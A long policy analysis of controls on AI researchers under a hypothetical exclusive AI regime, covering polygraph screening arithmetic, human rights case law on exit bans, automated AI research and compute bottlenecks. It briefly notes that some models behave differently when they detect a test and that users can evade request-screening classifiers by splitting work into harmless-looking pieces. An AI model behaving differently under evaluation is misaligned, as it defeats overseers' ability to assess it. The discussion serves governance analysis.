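The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why screening goes wrong even with a fairly good test. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate. The examiner can choose how suspicious a response must be before someone fails.

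- If the test is set to catch most spies, 8 of the 10 fail, and so do 1,598 innocent people.
- If the test is set to spare the innocent, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The main problem is that spies are rare. With 9,990 innocent people to test, even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than there are spies.

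The same error rates can be applied to a register of 5,000 researchers. At one violator in a thousand, as in the committee's example, five people would be breaking the rules. Scher's guess about the effect of a ban implies 50 to 500 violators.

| Violators among 5,000 | Strict test: violators caught | Strict test: innocent people who fail | Lenient test: violators who pass | Lenient test: innocent people who fail |
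|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 799 | 4 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 792 | 40 | 19 |
| 500 | 400 | 720 | 400 | 18 |

Somebody who fails the strict test has about a 1 in 200 chance of being guilty if there are five violators, and a little over a 1 in 3 chance if there are 500. The agency would not know how many violators there were. If there were five, and it spent 20 working days investigating each person who failed, it would need about 80 inspectors for a year, and nearly everyone they investigated would be innocent.

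The committee stressed that the arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy. It would apply to inspectors who judge honesty by a researcher's manner, or to software that scores people for suspicious behaviour. After the report, the US Energy Department cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

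Polygraph tests work much better on people whom other evidence already points to. The committee calculated that someone who fails a test with an accuracy of 0.80 has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty if half the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 per cent chance if one in a thousand is. Inspectors should therefore start with tips, payments or unexplained equipment, and question the people these lead to. Even then, the committee would treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for dismissal.

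### Signs that the checks are failing

A rising number of false accusations would be the easiest sign to see, if the agency published how many people it investigated and how many it cleared. If it cleared nearly everyone, it would be looking in the wrong places or setting its tests too strictly. The damage would grow over time, as innocent researchers who expected to be accused avoided inspectors, left the country, or stayed out of lawful AI work.

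A lack of tips is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody is breaking the rules or that nobody dares to report violations. The SEC's experience suggests that a working reporting channel attracts a steady flow of mistaken and trivial tips, so an AI agency that received almost none should suspect that people did not know about its channel or did not trust it. The agency could ask researchers in anonymous surveys whether they would use the channel.

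If outsiders' models improved more than their known chips and methods could explain, somebody might be doing banned research. Scher would have outside testers look for such gains. However, researchers cannot yet predict closely how capable a model will be from the amount of computation used, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A jump might also come from a leak or from copying another model's outputs. An unexplained gain would therefore justify an investigation but not an accusation, and testers could not examine a model that its makers kept entirely secret.

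### Political misuse

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to extend surveillance. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by applying them badly. Almost any expert critic of the sanctioned project would be on the register, so the agency could interview them, read their work messages and search their computers. Sting operations, which Scher also lists, would let officials tempt people into offences they might never otherwise have committed.

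Scher regards whistleblower channels as posing little risk of this kind. That seems too optimistic if informants are paid, since rewards for anonymous reports also appeal to people with grudges and to governments looking for an excuse to investigate someone. The Senate's chip bill contains two protections worth copying. Informants must swear to their information under penalty of perjury before receiving an award, and officials may bar anyone who repeatedly sends in reports that are not credible. Neither would restrain an agency that wanted to believe a false report, so a judge outside the agency should have to approve any search based on an informant's report.

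## Keeping the controls within human rights law

Human rights treaties give judges a standard for deciding appeals against being searched or placed on the register. The UN General Assembly adopted the two most important in 1966, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. Controls on researchers would limit five of the rights in these two treaties.

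| Right | Where it stands | Controls that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| to leave any country, including one's own | civil covenant, Article 12 | exit bans, travel approval |
| privacy | civil covenant, Article 17 | registers, interviews, device monitoring |
| freedom of expression | civil covenant, Article 19 | review of papers before publication |
| to earn a living by freely chosen work | economic covenant, Article 6 | licences, bans on jobs |
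| freedom to do scientific research | economic covenant, Article 15 | bans on research and collaboration |

The United States ratified the civil covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the economic one. China ratified the economic covenant in 2001 and signed the civil one in 1998, but has not ratified it. Most proposals depend on these two governments, and neither has ratified both treaties.

### When a state may limit a right

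Governments may limit all five rights. Under Article 12, a limit on leaving the country must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil covenant, explains the test in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). The law must use precise criteria and may not give officials unlimited discretion. The measure must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive one that can, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. Lawyers usually shorten the test to whether a measure is lawful, has a legitimate aim, is necessary and is proportionate.

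In an example that bears directly on AI researchers, the committee says a state would fail the test if it stopped people from leaving the country "merely on the ground that" they hold "State secrets". Its comments do not bind governments, but courts cite them. The committee also rejects rules that require people to get a permit to travel within their own country, but accepts that a state may keep outsiders away from a military zone. A government could therefore justify keeping outsiders away from an AI site more easily than requiring residents to get a pass to leave it, as the Soviet closed cities did.

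Courts apply similar tests to privacy and expression. The economic covenant, by contrast, allows limits on work and science only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", without mentioning national security. Preventing a catastrophe fits those words easily, but protecting one country's lead over another fits them less well. The committee that monitors the covenant adds in *General comment No. 25* (2020) that a state carries "a strict burden of justification" when it limits the content of research, and should keep any backward step only for as long as it is needed.

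### The refuseniks

The Soviet Union ratified the civil covenant in 1973 but kept refusing exit visas to thousands of citizens, most of them Jews who wanted to emigrate. They became known as refuseniks. Officials often said that applicants knew secrets, even when they had not done secret work for years. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics, applied to leave in 1971, lost his post, and got out only in 1988. Some refusenik physicists held seminars in private flats to keep up with their field.

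About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984. Secrets do not become that much more sensitive in five years, but Moscow's relations with Washington had collapsed in that time. Officials used the secrecy rule to justify decisions they made on other grounds.

### Bartik and Soltysyak

Russia kept a version of the rule after 1991. Arkadiy Bartik had worked since 1977 for Raduga, a state bureau that designed rocket and space equipment. He handed back his secret papers and resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for the passport Russians need to travel abroad. On Raduga's recommendation, the passport office refused to issue one until 2001. A government commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons. A Moscow court asked other design bureaus whether the information in his workbooks was still sensitive, got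 no reply, and relied on the word of Raduga's deputy director.

Bartik took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a European treaty with nearly the same wording as Article 12. The government argued that the ban protected national security, that it was temporary, and that he had handled top-secret material until days before he left. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) the court accepted the aim of protecting national security but ruled unanimously against Russia because it could find no link between the ban and that aim. The Soviet Union had also censored letters and forbidden unsupervised contact with foreigners, but Russia had dropped those controls, so anyone with a secret could pass it on without leaving the country. Russian officials and judges had checked only whether the information was still secret, not whether a visit to his sick father endangered it or whether a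 milder measure would do.

Sergey Soltysyak, an officer at the Baikonur space launch site, seemed to have a weaker case. He had signed a contract allowing a temporary restriction on his rights, and the government said he had received a 20 per cent pay rise for this. It also argued that foreign agents or terrorists might obtain what he knew while he was abroad, where Russia could not easily protect him. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the court dismissed the danger of abduction as "mere conjecture", since nobody had assessed his individual risk. His consent made no difference, because a restriction that does not protect the secret is unjustified even if the person agreed to it. By then Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, that still stopped people who knew state secrets from travelling abroad privately.

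Ten more Russians won in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Gennadiy Berkovich, who worked for an air-defence weapons design bureau, had travelled to France, China and Greece for his employer while he knew current secrets, but could not go abroad after he left the job. Igor Boldyrev, a former soldier, could not attend his mother's funeral in Estonia. A Moscow court had held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance". The Strasbourg court held that a state must be able to justify a travel ban for as long as it lasts.

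The rulings did not change the law. When it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, Russia had promised to end the restrictions, but it still had them 22 years later. The Council expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. In July 2026, 6,642 applications against Russia were still pending, according to the court's *Press country profile* (2026).

### Do the rulings fit AI researchers?

The court's main argument applies more strongly to a compact training recipe than it did to rocket tests, because a researcher can email the recipe abroad. An exit ban therefore does almost nothing to protect the secrets most important to an exclusive regime.

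Tacit knowledge is different because it moves mainly with people, as it did with Gernot Zippe and the Soviet centrifuge. A foreign team that wanted someone's skill with very large training runs would need that person for months, though video calls might replace some visits. The court did not consider this kind of knowledge, so a government could argue that the missing link exists here. The argument would support banning someone from taking a job with a foreign AI programme, but not from visiting a sick father.

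### Four measures

No court has ruled on controls like these on AI researchers. The entries below are assessments based on the committees' comments and the European cases, which have no legal force in the United States or China.

| Measure | Lawful | Legitimate aim | Necessary | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidential register | if the law behind it is public | yes | for people who know a current secret | if the agency deletes old entries |
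| two-year travel limit | if the criteria are precise | yes | rarely | not as a general rule |
| lifetime ban on AI work | yes | yes | no | no |
| continuous device monitoring | if the law sets limits | yes | on the sanctioned project's machines | not on private phones |

A government may keep the names on a register confidential, but it must publish the rules. Russian police once entered a human rights activist in a database that alerted them whenever he bought a train or plane ticket. He won *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011) because the order that set up the database was secret, so nobody could know the grounds for being listed or how long the police would keep the information. In an earlier Swedish case, the court let the security police refuse to show people their whole files, but objected to their keeping decades-old notes on the politics of most of the applicants. A register of AI researchers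 would probably pass if the agency told people that they were on it, let a judge see the full entry, and removed those whose knowledge was out of date.

The travel limit fails mainly because it lasts too long. If outsiders find most compact recipes within about six months, the last eighteen months of a two-year ban do nothing to protect those recipes. Bulgaria once barred a man from leaving for two years because the United States had deported him for breaking the terms of his visa. He challenged the ban and won in 2012 because officials had imposed it automatically, without considering his circumstances. A travel limit would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it identified the secret it protected, covered only a few destinations or employers, and allowed for family emergencies. In most cases, a duty to report trips in advance, combined with a ban on foreign frontier work, would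 work as well.

A lifetime ban on AI work would also cover hospital software and the safety testing that the regime needs. Lithuania barred former KGB officers from public posts and many private jobs for ten years, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban on private jobs. The comparison is loose because that ban was based on past loyalty rather than dangerous knowledge, but a lifetime ban would last much longer. A general law banning everyone from frontier research outside the sanctioned project would be easier to defend, because it would leave researchers free to do other AI work and would end when the regime did.

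Whether continuous monitoring is lawful depends more on where it happens than on the technology used. Staff of the sanctioned project could expect their employer to record everything on its computers, provided that it told them so. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because nobody had established whether he knew how closely the company was watching. Monitoring the phones of 5,000 people who have left the field would also expose their families, doctors and lawyers. Russia cited a 1978 judgment that accepted secret surveillance in West Germany, but the German law allowed wiretaps only on grounds for suspecting a serious offence, for three months at a time and under an independent commission. It did not allow monitoring everyone on a list without suspicion. Such monitoring would also raise false alarms,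 which make it hard to call necessary.

### China's exit rules under the same test

Decree No. 841, which allows exit bans for breaches of technology-export rules, is the closest real-world test of such controls. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that it gives officials more discretion to arbitrarily bar people from leaving, and so violates the right to leave. The group objects to "ill-defined reasons of national security and risk", as quoted in IANS's *China's new decree imposing exit restrictions on nationals, foreigners sparks concern* (2026). The lawyers Song and Guan read the decree more favourably, as an attempt to balance openness and security.

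The decree meets more of the test than Russia's law did, because its restrictions do not depend on secret knowledge alone. But its loose wording, open-ended technology bans and exceptions to the duty to give reasons would count against it. Human Rights Watch criticized the decree the day after it took effect, so it was judging the wording, not how officials use it.

The reported travel approvals for AI staff do worse, because no published law sets out who needs approval. The Human Rights Committee lists several similar practices as obstacles to leaving a country, including demands for a supporting statement from an employer and limits on families travelling together. It also expects states to protect people from private interference, so a government could not excuse itself because a company holds the passports. But China has not ratified the civil covenant, so the committee cannot examine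 any of this. Critics have to rely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty.

### Whether a catastrophe would justify more

Supporters of stricter controls can argue that a recipe for dangerous AI might kill millions of people, which nobody suggested about Bartik's trip to Germany, and that a state also has a duty to protect everyone else's lives. If a measure lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people on average, and travel limits on 5,000 researchers look small by comparison.

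This argument would justify too much, because with stakes so large almost any restriction becomes proportionate, including detention. It also depends on a figure that nobody can measure. However large the danger, a government must still show that the measure would reduce the risk and that nothing milder would work as well. An exit ban fails this test if researchers can still send the same know-how abroad by email.

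A state that needs stricter controls than the treaties normally allow can derogate, which means temporarily suspending some treaty duties in an emergency. Article 4 of the civil covenant requires an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and permits only what the situation strictly requires. States may never suspend the ban on torture or certain other protections, but they may suspend the rights to leave, to privacy and to free expression. The economic covenant has no derogation clause.

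Whether AI would qualify as an emergency depends on how close the danger must be. Amnesty International's *Freedom of movement under international law* refers readers to the Siracusa Principles, a 1984 statement by legal experts, which require an actual or imminent danger. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI poses one. But in 2009 the European court, ruling on British detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001, held that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It also observed that it had never required an emergency to be temporary. Britain still lost, because it had detained only foreign suspects although some of its own citizens were thought equally dangerous. A rule aimed only at foreign researchers would invite the same objection.

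The Covid-19 pandemic is the best precedent for supporters of exit bans on AI researchers. In March 2020 Australia, a democracy, barred its own citizens from leaving without an exemption, a much broader ban than any proposed for AI. It lifted the ban for vaccinated people in November 2021. But Australians could follow infections and vaccinations in daily figures, and no comparable count would show when the danger from AI had passed.

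Critics cite powers that lasted much longer. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 after bombings in Birmingham, and kept versions of it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Russia kept the Soviet travel ban after the Soviet Union dissolved. Under an exclusive regime, the government that decides whether the emergency continues may also own the only lawful frontier project, which gives it another motive to prolong the emergency.

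States could instead write the powers into a new treaty. This would be better than improvising in a crisis, because legislatures would debate the treaty in advance and its text could name each power and its limits. A new treaty would not by itself release its members from their obligations to the other parties to the covenants. A binding UN Security Council resolution could override conflicting treaties, and the Council has already ordered states to refuse entry to named people involved in the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes.

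The Council's lists have also trapped innocent people. In 2001 the Council listed Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman living in an Italian enclave within Switzerland, as a terrorist financier. Switzerland then would not let him cross its territory, so for years he could hardly leave an area of less than two square kilometres. Swiss investigators found no case against him, and he won in the European court in 2012. A council dominated by the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would need an outside body with the power to remove names.

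### Compensation, appeal and expiry

The Russian cases show that formal safeguards can fail in practice. The judges in *Berkovich* refused to count the pay rises as compensation because the rises had rewarded the handling of secrets and ended with the job, while the ban continued. The court awarded Bartik €3,000 for five years, or €600 a year, which is too little to deter any government. Payment should last as long as the restriction and reflect what the person loses. At the modest stipend suggested earlier, restricting 100 people would cost $20 million a year, giving the agency a reason to keep its list short.

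An appeal has to be fast and examine the substance. Bartik waited 32 months from the refusal to the final Russian ruling, longer than a two-year limit would last. Berkovich could not use the official commission because it had stopped holding hearings in 2004 and the government then disbanded it. For AI researchers, a judge could decide within a month whether the information is still secret and whether a milder rule would protect it. The agency should have to prove its case. If it cannot show the researcher the evidence, a lawyer with security clearance could see it and argue on the researcher's behalf, as happens in some British hearings. The researcher would still need to know enough of the accusation to answer it.

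Restrictions under Russia's law normally expired five years after a person's last access to secrets. That was too crude, because many secrets go out of date much sooner. Each restriction on an AI researcher could end after six months unless the agency persuaded a judge to renew it, or as soon as someone published the method it protected.

The law behind the restrictions needs its own expiry date. A simple renewal vote may not be enough, since the British Parliament renewed its temporary terrorism powers year after year. Under South Africa's constitution, Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 per cent.

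## When AI systems do the research

Registers, travel limits and interviews are designed for people who do the research and carry the know-how. By late 2026, AI systems had taken over some of the research at the leading companies, though the companies and their outside assessors disagree about how much.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. The 26 per cent describes who leads the work, so it could rise without research getting any faster. It also relies on ratings by Anthropic's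 own models. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report and found several faults, including a small sample and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

METR then tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October, a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is a combined index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models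 About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to withhold information that might help other developers. An exclusive regime would face the same conflict between outside checking and secrecy, since data showing how fast the sanctioned project is moving, and why, would also hint at its methods.

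Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. It had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Both companies could be right, because they may automate at different rates and they use different indexes. DeepMind's view may be shifting. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind leader, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

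*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were measurable, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can search for a method when a quick test exists, as one does for most compact recipes for improving small models. It is weaker evidence that AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

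The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of a scenario the group published in 2025. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, previously gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on a guess by METR, which would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

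More recent evidence supports this view but doesn't settle the date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the skills needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure, which would be a problem for any rule that takes effect at a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

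### Expertise in a file

The argument that controls on people will become obsolete starts with training, which turns a huge body of code, papers and data into model weights. A model that can do research therefore holds some of the skill of the people who produced that material. Anyone who has the weights can copy all of the model's skill in hours, whereas a weapons designer's skill took years to learn and left with the designer.

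One test of such skill, CORE-Bench, checks whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and could solve nearly all of the test fifteen months later. The British laser builders of 1971 could not reproduce a result from papers alone, but their task was harder because they had no files to run and had to build the device by hand.

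A group without experts could use such a model to look for recipes itself. In the earlier example, two outside teams needed about fifty months on average to find a method. If AI systems do as much searching as eight more teams, the average wait falls to ten months. Copies of one model tend to try the same ideas, so a hundred copies probably do the work of far fewer than a hundred teams, though they can run day and night.

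Most of the controls on people would miss research done by AI systems. A model does not appear on a register, and exit bans and stipends have no effect on a file. A secret project would also employ fewer people who might report it. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of informing the authorities in a given year. Inspectors would then have a 99 per cent chance of hearing about a project of 500 people that year, but only an 18 per cent chance of hearing about a project of 20.

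### People still choose the direction

AI cannot yet do all of the research itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". As long as AI cannot do this alone, a group with a good model but no experts will waste much of its effort.

This reply is getting weaker. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one the human researcher chose. Claude's judgement matched the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A government therefore most needs to watch the researchers who are good at choosing directions, and their number is probably falling.

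In another reply, Scher cites *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) and argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. An inspector could record everything an AI system reads and writes while doing research, which no court would allow for 5,000 people who had left the field. But people instruct these systems, often in long and candid conversations. An inspector who reads the model's side of a conversation has usually read the user's side too, so the objections are weaker but still apply.

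The last reply is that experiments need chips, which governments can control. How much this helps depends on whether plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power.

### Would a shortage of chips hold back automated research?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra computation, while at 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation. A standard formula sets research output at (½*C*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *C* is computation, *L* is labour and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). The equal weights are an assumption. The table keeps computation fixed and gives the resulting speed of research as a multiple of today's.

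| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the values in the last four rows differ by less than a factor of three. The large disagreements appear only when AI has multiplied labour far beyond what companies have experienced, so past data can hardly settle them.

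Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted a formula of this type to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computation alike, they estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, which would let AI labour replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best models at the time, the estimate was close to zero. The data cover only four companies, and the answer depends on whether important experiments have to be large.

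Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), expects a chip shortage to slow automated research but not stop it from accelerating, at least at first. He argues that estimates from ordinary industries are a poor guide to a workforce that multiplies and becomes more skilled at the same time. AI researchers short of chips could also run smaller experiments and choose them better. The main opposing evidence is a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Scher, which found that several of the most important improvements in AI algorithms work differently at small and large scales, so small experiments would mislead researchers who relied on them.

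A dispute about the productivity of Anthropic's staff depends on the same question. The company reported that its model Claude Mythos made employees about four times as productive, and estimated that they would have to become roughly 40 times as productive to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around five times. In the formula above, Anthropic's estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5 and Redwood's to about 0.75. Without more chips, research could never go more than twice as fast under the first, but could go up to eight times as fast under the second. METR later found that progress had already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which fits Redwood's estimate better unless Anthropic's staff had become enormously more productive in the meantime.

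Outsiders under an exclusive regime would need chips to run AI researchers as well as chips for their experiments. Suppose a group keeps the sixteen H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, and uses half for AI researchers and half for experiments. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight comparable chips could generate about 14,800 tokens a second, enough to run nearly 500 copies of a model at 30 tokens a second each. However, DeepSeek spread its model over many servers, and a leading open model would not fit into the memory of eight H100s unless the group compressed it. At a tenth of DeepSeek's efficiency, the group could still run about 50 AI researchers.

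The other eight chips would be enough for many useful experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more than about 10²¹ FLOP to develop. Eight H100s perform that many operations in a day and a half, so in a year they could complete about 250 projects of that size, or perhaps a few dozen after allowing for failed attempts. A shortage of ideas has therefore protected compact recipes more than a shortage of chips has, and automation would remove that protection. Methods that help only in large training runs would stay out of the group's reach however many AI researchers it had.

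### Controls on the models

Governments could respond by controlling automated researchers more directly. Scher points out that a secret automated project needs both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Withholding either would be enough to stop it.

As models take over more of the research, part of the know-how moves out of people's heads and into the model's weights, a file that guards can lock up. Weights are in one respect easier to guard than know-how, because the file takes far longer to smuggle out than a short recipe. But a thief who got the file would have all of the model's research skill at once, and Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. The sanctioned project would need RAND's highest security level for any model good at AI research, even one it never meant to release. The closest precedent for keeping such software from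 spreading is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its control list.

**Screening what people ask models to do.** Companies already run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect banned uses of their models. A government could require them to also screen every request, output and use of tools for restricted research. Scher thinks companies could add this category fairly easily but would find it hard to prove to inspectors that the screening covered everything. Users could also disguise their work, for example by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Many lawful requests would look suspicious, since a hospital and a secret project both need help with training code.

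**Approving models for monitored chips.** Inspectors could instead restrict which models chips may run. A blocklist would name forbidden models, and an allowlist would permit only those that inspectors had approved. Scher leans towards the allowlist because nobody can be sure that an unexamined model cannot do research. The chips would have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The nearest precedent is copy protection for films and games, which pirates have repeatedly defeated.

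**Limiting models' skill at AI research.** Developers could be required to build models that are poor researchers. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check the data, but no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Programming is also one of the most valuable uses of models, so the rule would take a useful tool from millions of people, although it is meant to hinder only a few.

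All of these measures would have to exempt the sanctioned project, which would then own the only lawful automated AI researcher. They would also apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so screening and allowlists give high confidence only if inspectors have found nearly all the relevant clusters.

### The floor that open models set

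None of these controls can reach weights that people have already downloaded. Copies sit on private computers in many countries, and their owners can run, alter or share them. Anyone with enough chips will therefore keep at least the research ability of the best open model at the start of the regime.

Open models have usually trailed closed ones by several months, so the floor would be close to the frontier when governments acted. Scher and colleagues designed their halt to take effect before AI could automate AI research, and they point out that training some strong open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took only about five times the computation their treaty would allow. In late 2026, when even the best closed models could not do the most important work alone, the floor was probably a capable assistant. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and open developers stay equally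 far behind, people could download something close to a superhuman AI researcher by 2028. A government that wants a lower floor would have to stop such releases first, in every country with a strong open developer.

The floor can also rise after releases stop. Users learn to combine models with better tools and to divide tasks among many copies, and MIRI's draft would still let them do some further training on existing models. Restricting publication of these techniques would slow the rise but could not reverse it.

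### Which controls on people still matter

The answer depends on how far outsiders have automated their research. If the sanctioned project had replaced all its researchers with AI while everyone else still relied on human experts using older models, the register and the travel rules would remain useful, provided that the project's weights stayed secret. The table classifies the cases by what outsiders can do.

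| Control on people | Partial automation | Near-complete automation | Complete automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| register and interviews | thousands of researchers | a few hundred people who choose directions | people who buy or run large numbers of chips |
| limits on foreign jobs | useful, mainly for skill with large runs | useful for the same few hundred | almost no value |
| stipends and hiring | useful | useful and much cheaper | almost no value |
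| review of papers | delays many methods | delays mainly methods that need large clusters | the same, for as long as chip controls hold |
| rewards for informants | useful | useful, but with fewer possible informants | the main way to find hidden chips |

**Partial automation** is roughly the situation in late 2026. AI writes most of the code and runs many experiments, while people decide what to try and judge the results. Controls on people keep most of their value, but AI assistance shortens how long a compact recipe stays secret, so restrictions tied to particular recipes should end sooner.

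Near-complete automation would leave few people whose judgement AI could not match. Registering 300 such people and interviewing each of them four times a year would take only 24 inspectors on the earlier assumptions. Paying each of the 300 a stipend of $1 million a year would cost $300 million annually. The agency would have trouble choosing them, because good research judgement is harder to identify from records than access to a recipe, and because people would enter and leave the group as models improved.

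Complete automation of AI research would make scientific expertise almost irrelevant to containment. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself and only computation limits the pace. A secret project would then need chips, electricity and a copy of a capable model, but might employ no AI researchers. Inspectors would therefore do better to interview data-centre engineers, chip dealers and customs officers. Someone would still have to buy the equipment and connect the power, so rewards for informants would remain useful after most other controls on people had lost their value.

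Controls on the staff of the sanctioned project would become more important in every case. Automation would let the project employ fewer people, perhaps 50 instead of 1,000, which would make a spy much less likely. Those 50 might not understand every method their models had invented, and so would take less know-how with them if they left. But any of them who could copy the models' weights could give a rival the entire automated research team. The project would need to vet them more strictly than it had vetted its larger staff, and require two of them to approve any access to the weights.

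Automating research would also change the legal position of everyone outside the project. Under human rights law, a restriction must be able to achieve its purpose. Once a freely available model can rediscover what a former researcher knows, the agency can no longer show that limiting that person's travel or work protects anything, so a judge should refuse to renew the restriction.

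## Estimating how much time the controls buy

Controls on papers, people and models only delay outsiders, so their value depends on how many years they add. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP of training on the day the regime begins, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Better algorithms will then reduce the computation needed. Once it reaches 10²² FLOP, the draft no longer requires approval for the run, and the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep outside monitored sites could finish it in about a week. The controls have to postpone this hundredfold reduction.

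The estimate starts from an assumption about what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, every tenfold error in the assumed scale shifts the estimate by about two years.

### How fast algorithms improve

The usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, training data and skill at predicting the next word in standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the date, which captures how much better a newer model does with the same resources. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year.

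If algorithmic efficiency improves exactly threefold each year, the capability needs 10²⁴/3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10²² FLOP when 3ᵗ = 100, after about 4.2 years. The study's margin of error, a halving time of five to fourteen months, gives a range from under three years to almost eight.

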